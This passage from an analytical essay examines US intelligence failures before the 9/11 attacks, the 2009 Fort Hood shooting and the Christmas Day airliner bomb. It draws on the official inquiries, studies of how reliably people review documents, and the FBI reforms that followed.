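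The two men also had many contacts with a long-standing FBI informant. In the summer of 2000 the informant told an FBI agent about two young Saudis called Nawaf and Khalid. The agent asked for their surnames but did not get them, and he had no reason to insist. He later testified that if he had known what the CIA knew, his office would immediately have opened investigations and used every technique it had, though he was judging his own office in hindsight. The Joint Inquiry called the informant's contacts with the men perhaps the intelligence agencies' best chance to unravel the plot, while acknowledging that what an investigation would have found is speculation. The CIA knew who the men were, but that information did not reach the FBI agent, whose informant knew where they were.

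### Four chances in 2001

The 9/11 Commission identified four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have returned to the two men.

The first came in January. Al-Qaeda had bombed the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen three months earlier, and investigators had learned that a man known as Khallad helped to direct the attack. A source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI looked at two surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and said he was 90 percent certain that one showed Khallad. This linked Mihdhar to one of the men behind the bombing. The CIA did not resume its search for Mihdhar and did not tell the FBI's Cole investigators. The FBI agent who worked with the source could not understand his languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal operational reports that the agent could not see.

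The source had also misidentified the man in the photograph. After the attacks, the FBI found that he was Hazmi and that Khallad was in a different picture. Khallad had been at the meeting, so the CIA had reached a correct conclusion from a mistaken identification. Mihdhar was abroad at the time of the identification and his visa had expired, so putting him on the watchlist could have stopped him from getting another.

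In May a CIA officer on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", wondered where the next attack would come and remembered the Malaysian episode. On 15 May he and a CIA official reread many of the old cables, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. John concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not check whether either man was in the United States. He was knowledgeable and worried, and he had the items together, but he still missed what they meant for the United States.

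On 11 June an FBI analyst, "Jane", showed three of the photographs to the Cole investigators in New York. The investigators asked who the people were and why anyone had followed them. Jane had found NSA reports on the meeting, but the reports carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission from the Justice Department. The restriction was part of "the wall", rules meant to keep intelligence surveillance separate from prosecutions. A CIA analyst in the room, "Dave", knew about the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and the identification of Khallad. He did not mention them, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew anything. The agents learned Mihdhar's name and little else. Two days later Mihdhar obtained a new visa, and on 4 July he landed in New York.

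That summer John asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, "Mary", to go through the Malaysian material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable and understood at once what the two cables meant together. The immigration service confirmed the next day that Mihdhar had entered the United States in July. On 23 August the CIA asked for both men, who were already in the country, to be put on the watchlist, and they were on it by the next day.

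The last failure was in the search for Mihdhar. Jane sent the request to the FBI's New York office on 28 August, labelled "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. An experienced Cole investigator asked to join, and she told him the wall forbade it. The Commission found that she and her colleagues had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had already approved sharing its information with criminal investigators, and the search could have been part of the existing Cole case. Instead, the office gave it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he wrote to the Los Angeles office for help.

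Neither inquiry sorted these episodes by type, and several fit more than one.

| When | What someone knew | Who knew it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1999 | Hazmi's full name and his link to a suspected terrorist facility | NSA | Recognition; volume, through the reporting threshold |
| January 2000 | Mihdhar's full name, passport and American visa | CIA | Ownership; access for the FBI |
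| March 2000 | Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | CIA | Ownership; possibly volume |
| During 2000 | Contacts between "Khaled" and the facility | NSA | Recognition; ownership |
| Summer 2000 | "Nawaf" and "Khalid" were in San Diego | FBI, San Diego | Access |
| January 2001 | Mihdhar's link to a planner of the Cole bombing | CIA | Recognition; access |
| May 2001 | The visa and the flight, read together | CIA officers | Recognition |
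| June 2001 | The visa, the flight and the link to Khallad | CIA analyst at the New York meeting | Access |
| August 2001 | Mihdhar was in the country, and Hazmi might be | FBI | Ownership; access |

Volume appears in only two of the nine rows. Reading the file was relatively easy once an analyst had a reason to look. John and his colleague reread many of the cables in a day, and Mary found the decisive pair in four weeks of spare time. Overload still contributed to the failure, because people with too much to read rely on shortcuts such as a reporting threshold or a label on a cable, and these shortcuts hid Hazmi twice.

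### Phoenix, Minneapolis and the untranslated intercepts

Two other FBI offices had relevant information that summer. On 10 July an agent in Phoenix sent a memo to eight colleagues at headquarters and in New York. He suspected that bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies and seek access to the students' visa information. Only three of the eight recalled having read the memo before the attacks. A headquarters specialist forwarded the memo to the Portland office because it named someone who might interest agents there.

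The agent had expected his memo to land at "the bottom of the pile". He had no reliable way to search the FBI's computer system for similar reports, and did not know that another field office had raised concerns about Middle Eastern flight students in 1998. According to the 9/11 Commission, he was mainly worried about someone planting explosives on an aircraft, and acting on his recommendations would not have exposed the plot. But the Commission thought the memo could have made the FBI take the next flight student it investigated more seriously.

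Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying, enrolled at a Minnesota flight school to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Staff there grew suspicious and called the FBI, and on 16 August 2001 immigration agents arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI's Minneapolis agents suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search his belongings under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows secret warrants against agents of a foreign power. French officials had linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya. Any international terrorist group would have counted as a foreign power, but FBI staff wrongly believed that the law required a "recognized" one, so the Minneapolis agents spent their time trying to connect the Chechen rebels to al-Qaeda.

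Moussaoui's belongings included letters signed by Yazid Sufaat, who owned the Kuala Lumpur flat where Mihdhar and Hazmi had stayed. A search of the belongings could have connected the two investigations if someone had recognised Sufaat's name. On 23 August, the day the CIA asked to have Mihdhar and Hazmi watchlisted, Tenet received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded Moussaoui's case as the FBI's and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The same FBI headquarters unit handled both Moussaoui and the Phoenix memo, and its chief testified that nobody there had connected them.

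The third item looks most like pure overload. On 10 September the NSA intercepted two conversations abroad that suggested something significant would happen the next day, and it translated them on 12 September. Faster translation would probably have achieved little, because the speakers did not indicate a place or a type of attack, and the Joint Inquiry could not establish that they were talking about the hijackings. The NSA had already reported at least 33 communications that year indicating a possible imminent attack.

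The backlogs were real, but the best-known figures should be read with caution. The head of the FBI's language services told the inquiry that 35 percent of the Arabic material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had gone unreviewed or untranslated, and that the share would rise to 41 percent in 2003 without more Arabic speakers. The inquiry also reported that the intelligence agencies had only 30 percent language readiness before the attacks, but that figure came from an NSA official describing readiness during the inquiry, when it was low partly because the agency had moved linguists into counterterrorism after the attacks. The FBI's computer system showed 68,000 unassigned counterterrorism leads going back to 1995. The chief of the FBI unit that received the Phoenix memo testified that staff had handled many such leads by email without recording it, so nobody could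 say how much work was left undone.

The FBI added more than 620 linguists after the attacks, but nearly 24 percent of its current counterterrorism and counterintelligence intercepts still went unmonitored, according to a 2004 audit that the Middle East Forum's *Lost in Translation* reproduces. The auditors concluded that the amount of material collected kept growing faster than the FBI's ability to translate it, the Washington Times reported in 2004.

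### Nobody in charge

The 9/11 Commission found that nobody was firmly in charge of the case in any of the examples it examined. Nobody could draw on intelligence from the whole government, give tasks to several agencies, follow their progress and take obstacles to someone able to remove them. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs for the same patient, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. It considered "connecting the dots", the phrase public discussion soon settled on, too narrow a label, along with "watchlisting" and "information sharing", because these described symptoms of the problem and not its cause.

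The diagnosis fits Mihdhar and Hazmi well, and it also fits Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. A court had indicted him in 1996 over an earlier plot, so the CIA gave his case to a branch responsible for catching fugitives. In June 2001 the CIA received a report that he was sending people to the United States to carry out terrorist activities for bin Laden. Its analysts were also studying a man called "Mukhtar", who seemed to be planning attacks with one of bin Laden's lieutenants. On 28 August the bin Laden unit received a cable identifying "Mukhtar" as Mohammed's nickname. The fugitive branch had no analysts, and no other unit was assigned to work out what he was doing, so nobody combined the reports.

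The Commission thought it unlikely that a watchlist entry alone would have prevented the attacks, because al-Qaeda had adapted when other members failed to get into the country and because neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot. As an example of this adaptation, the Joint Inquiry describes Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an associate of three of the pilots, who applied for an American visa four times without success and then helped the plot by sending money from Germany. The Commission thought that arresting Mihdhar and Hazmi in late August 2001 could have derailed the plan, though it wrote that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time. The two judgments are compatible because an arrest would have left al-Qaeda much less time to respond. It would have had twenty months to replace the men if border officers had turned them away in January 2000. After an arrest two weeks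 before the attacks, the others would have had to decide quickly whether the plot was still secret.

It is less clear whether the country lacked an official with enough authority or one willing to use it. In December 1998 Tenet told his deputies that they were at war with bin Laden and to spare no people or resources. Yet the Counterterrorist Center had only three analysts working full time on al-Qaeda until 2000, and five after that. The Joint Inquiry left the question open, finding Tenet "either unwilling or unable" to mobilise the agencies. Senator Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, blamed both the man and the weakness of his office in his additional views, *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform*. A more powerful post would fix only the lack of authority. Congress created one anyway in 2004, a director of national intelligence, along with a centre for combining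 counterterrorism information. The failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 tested both.

### Hindsight and the inquiries' story

The investigators had a list of nineteen names to search for, which nobody had before the attacks. A search for "Mihdhar" in 2002 brought up his whole history without the material that had surrounded it in 2001, which included suspected plots in Yemen, Italy, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The FBI's head of counterterrorism put the chance that the expected attack would come overseas at 98 percent, and most of his colleagues agreed. Hindsight bias is also hard to notice in oneself. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their judgment.

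One way to correct for hindsight is to give weight only to judgments that people made at the time, before they knew what would happen. Some of the criticism is then unjustified, because officials had no good reason to single out the intercepts of 10 September, and CIA staff openly doubted that the real Khalid Sheikh Mohammed would do what the June report described. Other criticism is still justified. In March 2000 an officer at an overseas station remarked on Hazmi's trip to the United States, and the Counterterrorist Center's own guidance was to watchlist people like him. In June 2001 the New York agents asked the right questions about the photographs, and in August one of them wrote in an angry email that "someday someone will die" because of the wall.

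The size of the backlog also suggests that watchlisting was feasible. In the weeks after the attacks, CIA staff reviewed more than 1,500 intelligence reports that they had never given to the State Department for watchlisting. They identified 150 suspected terrorists and added 58 names to the watchlist, about one for every 26 reports. The work was tedious, but it had a far higher yield than most searches for rare items.

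Richard Posner, a federal judge, reviewed the Commission's report for The New York Times in 2004 and later wrote a book on preventing surprise attacks. He argued that governments find it very hard to act against a kind of attack that has never happened, since they can't guard against every imaginable disaster. He also thought that the Commission's story did not support its main proposal, a more centralised intelligence system, which could suppress competing opinions. Betts had earlier made a similar point, that a merged agency loses its second opinion. Posner's argument about new kinds of attack is strong for suicide hijackings, which few analysts had considered seriously. It is weaker for Mihdhar and Hazmi, because the presence of two al-Qaeda associates in the country was urgent whether or not anyone foresaw a hijacking.

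Paul Pillar, deputy head of the Counterterrorist Center in the late 1990s, accused the Commission of selecting and arranging its material to support the reorganisation it wanted, and of neglecting the agencies' broad analysis of al-Qaeda. He was defending work he had helped to direct, but the inquiries' own reports contain evidence on his side, showing that leaders had plenty of general warnings. A 1995 national estimate warned of a new breed of terrorists not tied to any state. Between January and September 2001, the President's daily briefings carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden, including one on 6 August headlined "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". The neglect of the two men in San Diego was a separate failure, which Pillar's complaint does not excuse.

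The political scientist Amy Zegart accepted more of the inquiries' findings but looked for an earlier cause. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI could have disrupted the plot but did not. She argued that individual mistakes explain little, because the agencies had failed to adapt after the Cold War ended. Their staff resisted change, presidents and members of Congress gained little by forcing it, and the American system of government made reform easy to block. The count of 23 depends on hindsight, but her other main evidence does not. Between 1991 and 2001 a dozen official and private studies made 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence. The agencies fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268.

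Her explanation fits failures that recurred across agencies, such as the low status of analysts. In 2000 the FBI transferred five of its al-Qaeda analysts to help with individual cases, and a former chief of their unit testified that this "gutted" the unit's expertise. Her explanation is less useful for predicting which item an agency will miss. A neglected recommendation also doesn't prove a failure to adapt, since some recommendations are bad and some conflict with others.

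All of these explanations come from studying an attack that succeeded, which creates a selection problem. Investigators of intelligence failures always find unread cables, rivalry between agencies and ignored warnings. If these are just as common in the files on foiled plots, they are normal features of intelligence work and do not explain why some attacks succeed. Investigators would have to study foiled plots as well to find out.

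Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes. In a 2011 article he examined 176 plots against American targets that failed or were foiled over 25 years, and in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) he set well-known failures beside successes. He paired Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike, and Admiral Nimitz trusted them enough to lay an ambush. Dahl concluded that broad strategic warning is common but rarely prevents an attack, and that success usually requires specific information about the plot and decision-makers who are ready to act on it. In the terrorism cases, that information came mostly from informants, tips from the public and ordinary police work, and seldom from an imaginative reading of scattered reports.

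His comparison weakens the idea that better puzzle-solving would have been enough, but it has a selection problem. His list leaves out plots that fell apart without anyone noticing, and a warning tends to look specific once the plot behind it is known. The events of 2001 fit his argument awkwardly. Senior officials were receptive to the general warnings that summer, closing the embassy in Yemen and moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. The CIA also had specific information: two names, a visa and a flight to Los Angeles. But the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone above the deputy chief of a section at FBI headquarters had a substantive discussion about the search for the two men, so the most alarmed officials never learned that there was anyone to look for.

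## Fort Hood and the Christmas Day bomb, 2009

Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center in 2004 to combine terrorism intelligence. It keeps a central database of known and suspected terrorists and passes names to the FBI-led Terrorist Screening Center, which runs the master watchlist and supplies extracts, such as the No Fly list, to the organisations that screen travellers. By 2009, analysts at the Counterterrorism Center and the CIA could see most of what other agencies had collected. In its review of the Christmas Day bomb case, the White House (2010) judged that the old barriers to sharing had "largely been overcome".

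On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in Texas and wounded more than forty. On 25 December Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. His device caught fire without exploding, and the crew restrained him. The US government had information about both men before the attacks.

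### Eighteen messages in San Diego

The FBI's director asked William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate how the bureau had handled Hasan. The Webster Commission interviewed everyone involved and repeated the key searches on the FBI's own systems. It published its report in 2012 with the classified passages blacked out.

Hasan came to the FBI's notice through Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen whose English sermons had a following among violent extremists. Visitors to Aulaqi's website could send him messages, which the site forwarded as emails. The FBI's San Diego office was investigating Aulaqi and collecting his communications. One agent and one analyst read everything that came in, and nobody else checked their work. The agent spent about three hours a day on the task, and the analyst about 40 percent of his time.

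Between 17 December 2008 and 16 June 2009, the reviewers read 7,143 documents. The Commission gives the average as 65 to 70 a working day, although 7,143 documents over about 125 working days is only 57 a day. In the busiest stretches, the average reached 132 a day. The analyst called it a "crushing volume". They also had to make several decisions about each document, including whether it was of interest and whether it needed translation.

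Eighteen of these documents, a quarter of one percent, were messages between Hasan and Aulaqi. Hasan wrote sixteen of them. The reviewers read every one and labelled them as follows.

| Date | Hasan's message | Reviewers' label |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December | Are Muslim soldiers who kill fellow American soldiers martyrs? | Of interest |
| 1 January | Praise for Iran's government; a question about Muslim unity | Not of interest |
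| 16 and 18 January | Two defences of Hamas rocket fire | Not of interest |
| 16 February | Two requests for a more private way to donate | Not of interest |
| 16 February | An invitation to present a $5,000 essay prize | Not of interest; changed the next day to of interest |
| 19 and 22 February | Replies to Aulaqi, with offers of help and details of his army career | Not of interest |
| 28 February | A survey of Muslim opinion | Not of interest |
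| 28 February | An article about an imam who served the US military | Of interest |
| 3 March | A question about paying for the website | Of interest, but not pertinent |
| 7 March | A request to keep his contact details | Possible foreign intelligence |
| 25 May | Praise for Aulaqi | Not of interest |
| 31 May | An argument that suicide bombing can be permissible | Analyst: needs review; agent: not of interest |
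| 16 June | A question about a lecture on trusting non-Muslims | Not of interest |

The agent dismissed the message about suicide bombing because Hasan seemed to be reporting someone else's opinion, although Hasan had added that the logic made sense to him. The Commission said that in hindsight it might disagree with some of the labels, but it declined to call them unreasonable because it could not compare the messages with the nearly 20,000 other documents the two men had read in the Aulaqi case since March 2008.

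emptywheel's *It's Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan's Emails Stuck Out* describes how bloggers also disagreed about the case. One argued that the first message should have caused alarm, because Hasan skipped the question of whether a Muslim could serve in the US military and went straight to asking about killing fellow soldiers. Another replied that an army officer's repeated approaches to Aulaqi deserved more attention, but that the wording of the messages would not have stood out among the other raw intelligence.

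The agent's handling of the second message supports the argument by Woods and colleagues that an item's meaning depends on its context. After flagging the first message, he searched the database to see whether Aulaqi had answered it. The search returned the message of 1 January, which he had dismissed a few days earlier. Seeing it beside the first message, he now thought it worth passing on, and he sent both to Washington.

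Nobody did this for the fourteen messages that followed. The FBI had designed the database in 2001 to record intercepts, and it had no tool for linking a new message to earlier ones from the same sender. The agent relied on his memory and notes, and the analyst used a spreadsheet. Neither wrote down Hasan's name, because he seemed irrelevant to the Aulaqi case. They read at least 3,000 more documents in the seven weeks after they alerted Washington.

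A search could also miss messages without the user noticing. The Webster Commission's full-text search for Hasan's email address returned nine of the eighteen messages, although the address appeared in all of them. Aulaqi's website put angle brackets around a sender's address, and the search engine did not recognise the address in that form. A search by participant found all eighteen. The agent had happened to use the participant search in January.

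### Five months and four hours in Washington

A colleague from the Defense Department had concluded that the sender was probably Nidal Malik Hasan, an officer at Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington. The military record listed him as a "Comm Officer", short for commissioned officer, but the colleague read this as "communications officer". The agent therefore feared that Hasan might be able to read the FBI's intelligence reports, and decided not to issue one about him, although it could have alerted senior defence officials.

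Instead, on 7 January 2009, he sent the FBI's Washington field office a "lead", a request for another office to investigate. He marked it routine and left the action to Washington's discretion. The FBI's search for Khalid al-Mihdhar had also gone out as routine, with 30 days to respond. In 2009 no written rule set a deadline for routine leads, but officers customarily had 90 days from the date of assignment.

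A supervisor in Washington did not read the lead for nearly fifty days, a delay that may have been partly due to threats against President Obama's inauguration. He gave it to a Defense Department investigator on the FBI's terrorism task force. The investigator first read it on 27 May, the day his work on it was due, and finished his assessment within four hours.

The officer looked at Hasan's electronic personnel file, about 65 pages in which superiors praised his research on Islam and military service. Hasan had just become a major. The officer had no access to files at the hospital, which showed that the directors of Hasan's training ranked him in the bottom quarter and had put him on probation. He searched the FBI's case files for Hasan's email address, found only the lead from San Diego, and concluded that Hasan had written to Aulaqi for his research.

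He did not search the database that held the messages, because he did not know it existed. When his supervisor asked whether he had checked all the FBI's databases, he said yes. Winter (2012), the Commission's deputy chair, testified to Congress in *Written Statement* that a search that day would have returned twelve more messages from Hasan and two replies from Aulaqi. Washington's written answer described Hasan's messages as "to date, unanswered", although Aulaqi had first replied on 19 February.

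The officer and his supervisor also decided not to interview Hasan, because they feared an interview would reveal that the FBI could read Aulaqi's messages and would damage Hasan's career. The Webster Commission rejected both reasons. FBI agents often interview people under a pretext, and the rule requiring the least intrusive method did not prevent them from asking further questions when a records check had not settled the matter.

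The San Diego office thought the assessment was "slim". One officer there found it so strange that he suspected Hasan was an informant for the Washington office. The San Diego agent knew the Washington supervisor but did not want to be "the heavy", so he had the Defense Department officer in San Diego question his counterpart in Washington. The counterpart replied by email that he would look again if San Diego had more information or wanted something specific done. The San Diego office did have more information, because its reviewers had read the later messages, but nobody there searched for them.

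Each office thought the other was responsible. Washington expected San Diego to forward any new messages, while San Diego assumed that Washington had searched the database. By custom the office that received a lead was responsible for it, but the FBI had not written this down. In 2000, several people at the CIA opened the cable about Nawaf al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, but none of them had the job of following it up. The Hasan lead, by contrast, had an assigned officer, who met the customary deadline.

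The Commission chose not to speculate about whether a better assessment would have prevented the shootings. The Washington supervisor said, in hindsight, that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages. Later surveillance would probably have added little. The Commission read the 184 surviving emails from the last two weeks on Hasan's private account and found no sign of an imminent attack. In one, he asked his brother to manage his money in case he died in Afghanistan, an ordinary request from a soldier about to deploy.

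### How reliably people review documents

The two San Diego reviewers had time to read everything, but a reviewer can read a document and still misjudge it. The Webster Commission, citing research on lawyers who review large collections of documents for lawsuits, reported that trained reviewers find only about 75 percent of the relevant documents and that two reviewers agree only about 75 percent of the time.

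In 2008 a US government research programme called the Text Retrieval Conference gave volunteers, most of them law students, 500 documents each. Their judgments of relevance matched those of earlier reviewers 71.3 percent of the time. In another study, two teams of lawyers separately reviewed 5,000 documents from a larger review for the telephone company Verizon, and agreed on 70 to 76 percent of them.

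Agreement measures consistency, not recall. If very few documents are relevant, two reviewers can agree on nearly all of them by rejecting almost everything, and still disagree about every important one. Judging legal relevance also differs from judging whether a stranger's email is a threat, and nobody tested the two San Diego reviewers. The volunteers worked at a similar pace, though, reviewing about 21.5 documents an hour, while the agent reviewed 65 in three hours. At that speed, the busiest stretches would have taken more than six hours a day.

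A recall of 75 percent can be too low when a case depends on several documents. Suppose five messages together reveal a threat, and a reviewer has a 75 percent chance of recognising each one as important. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. Adding an equally good, independent second reader raises the chance of catching each message to about 94 percent, and of catching all five to about 72 percent.

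Real misses are probably not independent. A reviewer who decides that a correspondent is a harmless enthusiast will tend to read the next message the same way. In the extreme case, he gets all five right or all five wrong, which raises the chance of catching the whole set to 75 percent but also raises the chance of missing every message from about one in a thousand to one in four. Real cases fall somewhere in between. A reviewer who doesn't connect the messages is less likely to carry over a mistaken impression, but also less likely to see a pattern.

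A second reader who works from the same assumptions adds less protection than the calculation suggests. When the San Diego analyst marked the suicide-bombing message for further review, the agent removed the mark. The agent made the opposite correction the day after the essay-prize message arrived.

The Commission recommended software that finds documents by meaning, so that a search for newspaper reporters would also find a message about journalism. It cited a 2009 test in which six professional reviewers found 51 percent of the relevant documents and such software found more than 95 percent. The Commission does not report how many irrelevant documents the software returned or who decided which documents were relevant, so the test does not show how much work the software would save.

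The FBI had also built an email-sorting tool that it measured as 96 to 98 percent accurate on the Aulaqi collection. The report redacts exactly what the tool looked for. Accuracy is a poor measure for finding something as rare as Hasan's messages, because a tool that never flagged anything would have been correct on 99.75 percent of the 7,143 documents.

### What the agencies held on Abdulmutallab

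On 18 November 2009 Abdulmutallab's father went to the American embassy in Abuja, Nigeria. He told officials that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists, and that his son had planned to travel to Yemen. The intelligence agencies were already collecting reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing attacks. Some of these reports were about a partly identified man whom the agencies now believe was Abdulmutallab. Most of the information arrived between mid-October and late December.

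The State Department checked whether he had an American visa, but someone had misspelled his name, so the search missed his valid visa and officials believed he had none. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), the most detailed public account of what went wrong, concluded that a search allowing for variant spellings, or a search by passport number, would probably have found the visa.

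Embassy officials recommended putting him on the No Fly list. Staff at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center entered his name in the central terrorist database, but decided that they had too little evidence against him for any of the watchlists. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they did not think the rules allowed them to give extra weight to a recommendation from the field. They could have strengthened the case with information from other databases they had access to, but did not search them all.

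At the CIA, a regional division did not search the databases that held related reports. The agency's Counterterrorism Center ran a name search that was too narrow to find the key reports. The CIA did not send another of its reports to other agencies until after the attack. At the FBI, a wrong setting in one analyst's computer profile hid relevant reports held in the bureau's own systems.

The committee listed fourteen points of failure. It separated the first two, on visas and watchlists, from the other twelve, on unconnected intelligence. Grouping all fourteen by cause makes them easier to compare with the failures of 2001.

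| What went wrong | The committee's points of failure |
|---|---|
| Searching | Visa not found and revoked; CIA division did not search; CIA name search too narrow; watchlisting office did no further research |
| Access | Reports did not reach every CIA office; key CIA report went out late; FBI analyst could not see relevant reports |
| Recognition | CIA analysts, National Counterterrorism Center analysts and others did not connect the reports; analysts focused on threats inside Yemen |
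| Action | No place on a watchlist; the National Security Agency (NSA) did not pursue chances to collect more, and did not nominate him for a watchlist |

The White House concluded that information sharing did "not appear to have contributed" to the failure. This is largely right for analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, who could see most of the material. It is too strong for the government as a whole, because the late CIA report and the FBI analyst's faulty profile both kept information from analysts. The White House review mentions the late report, but describes it as a human error.

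The two reviews also disagreed about the visa. The White House thought the State Department would have revoked it only if intelligence analysts had first connected the reports and had him watchlisted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence argued that the department had its own duty to judge who could enter the country, and that the embassy's information was enough. Under the Senate's approach, the department would not have to wait for other agencies, but it would revoke visas on weaker evidence. Officials told the committee that the relevant reports had been among thousands of others and that other threats had seemed more pressing, so the father's warning looks decisive only in hindsight.

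Abdulmutallab had also been in touch with Aulaqi. According to court papers that emptywheel quotes with some scepticism, he wrote to Aulaqi asking to join the jihad and received an encouraging reply. The San Diego reviewers may never have received that exchange, since they did not necessarily see everything the NSA collected. emptywheel faulted the Webster inquiry for leaving out Abdulmutallab's case, because the government had failed to act on intercepts about two future attackers within a few months.

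### Searches that found nothing

In January 2000 nobody asked the NSA to search its files for the name Nawaf. By 2009 officials did run searches, but some failed, and an empty result looked the same whether there was no record or the query was wrong. After failed searches, the State Department concluded that Abdulmutallab had no visa, and the Washington officer concluded that the FBI had nothing more on Hasan. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were just as unaware of how much their searches missed, but they had at least found many relevant documents.

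Director of National Intelligence Dennis Blair had a separate panel examine both cases. According to *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*, an article on the Federation of American Scientists website, the panel found that analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center had access to more than 28 databases. Most had a separate log-on, and analysts had to search them one by one before they could look for connections. The systems could not handle simple mistakes in a query. Analysts also could not search for everyone who had both possible links to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch and a passport or visa good for entry to the United States.

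Such a query might have found Abdulmutallab without his father's warning if the reports identified him well enough to match him to his visa record. The panel blamed software only in part, and also mentioned unclear responsibilities, confusion over the rules for handling information about Americans, and an "occasional lack of individual inquisitiveness".

The reforms had also created overlap. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center both analysed terrorism intelligence from all sources, which the White House described as a deliberate extra layer of protection. That layer failed in December 2009, when analysts at both were concentrating on attacks al-Qaeda might carry out inside Yemen. In 2001 most counterterrorism officials had likewise been focused on threats overseas. The arithmetic of the five messages also applies to organisations. If each of two offices has a one-in-four chance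 of missing a threat, both will miss it one time in sixteen if they work independently, but up to one time in four if they share the same expectations.

Congress had given the new Center the leading role, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The committee thought the Center had too few analysis staff and had not told its analysts to follow all the Yemeni branch's threats to the United States. The White House review acknowledged that White House staff had failed to notice this gap, but found no need for another reorganisation.

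### What the FBI changed

Within weeks of the shootings, the FBI began to notify the Defense Department whenever it investigated military personnel. Other changes followed over the next two years. The Webster Commission considered how each change would have affected the Hasan case.

| Change | Likely effect on the Hasan case, according to the Webster Commission |
|---|---|
| Notice to the Defense Department | A matter of conjecture; it would have depended on the department's response |
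| An end to discretionary leads | None; San Diego would still have let Washington decide what to do |
| A minimum set of searches for every terrorism assessment | Possibly significant; it would have sent Washington to the right database |
| Automatic links between related emails | Limited; Hasan's first seven messages came through a web form |
| Flags on selected communications, visible across cases | Would have caught some of the messages but not others |
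| Extra review of the most important collections | Uncertain without better search tools and quality control |

The most promising item was a written instruction to search certain databases by name. The FBI had sent it to its offices on 24 September 2009, six weeks before the shootings, but it took effect only on 15 November, ten days after. The Commission warned that a minimum set of searches could become a checklist that nobody goes beyond. It was also wary of fixed deadlines, because the Washington officer had met his by rushing the work.

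Its eighteen recommendations included written rules on who owned a lead and how to settle disputes between offices. It also recommended that the FBI appoint separate teams for very large collections. One would read new material as it arrived, another would look back over the whole collection for patterns, and managers would check samples of the reviewers' decisions. The San Diego review had included neither the retrospective reading nor the sampling.

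Giuliano (2012), head of the FBI's national security branch, gave the bureau's reply in *Statement of Mark F. Giuliano*. The FBI agreed with the principles behind all eighteen recommendations and said it had already begun carrying out the recommendations. It had set deadlines for completing leads, made the receiving office responsible for them, and named a senior official to settle disputes. The Commission had wanted to stop task force officers from leading investigations into employees of their own agencies, as the Defense Department officer had done with Hasan. The FBI preferred to decide case by case, because these officers know their agencies' systems. That knowledge had let the Washington officer correct San Diego's "communications officer" mistake, but the Commission thought his insider's view had made him too reluctant to interview Hasan.

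Training had been one of the clearest gaps. After the shootings, an officer on the San Diego task force found that fewer than half of his squad had heard of the database that held Hasan's messages. By 2012, new task force officers had to take a nine-day orientation course and learn the main databases within 90 days of joining. The Commission had asked for database training before they joined.

The FBI also replaced the database's search engine and built a system that searched more than fifty data sets with a single log-on. The Commission tried this system and found it impressive, but called it a short-term and "somewhat superficial" solution because it indexed the separate databases without combining them. The system still depended on the quality of each database. In August 2012, nearly three years after the shootings, Giuliano told Congress that the FBI was still finalising its rules for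 reviewing very large collections.

The FBI also began automatically opening assessments of certain Americans whose conduct met a trigger that is redacted in the published report. The Commission considered this appropriate after the two attacks, but thought it would have conflicted with civil liberties before Fort Hood. Many people had written to Aulaqi about fasting or divorce, and assessing all of them would have swept in far more innocent people than plotters. In a 2010 letter printed with the Commission's report, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the government was already collecting too much about innocent people. It wanted the law to require a link to suspected terrorist activity before any collection.

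## Data mining, analytic software and bulk collection, 2001 to 2016

In June 2001, the FBI signed a contract for software that would search all its databases with a single query, so that staff could find information "without having prior knowledge of its location". The contractor never delivered a working version. Such a tool could have helped the officer who assessed Nidal Hasan in 2009, before the Fort Hood shootings, because he did not know that the database holding Hasan's messages existed.

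After the attacks of 11 September, American agencies spent heavily on technical remedies of this kind. They bought large systems for storing and analysing files, considered using statistics to identify terrorists, and collected far more data. Auditors, testers and oversight boards later examined much of this work.

### Virtual Case File

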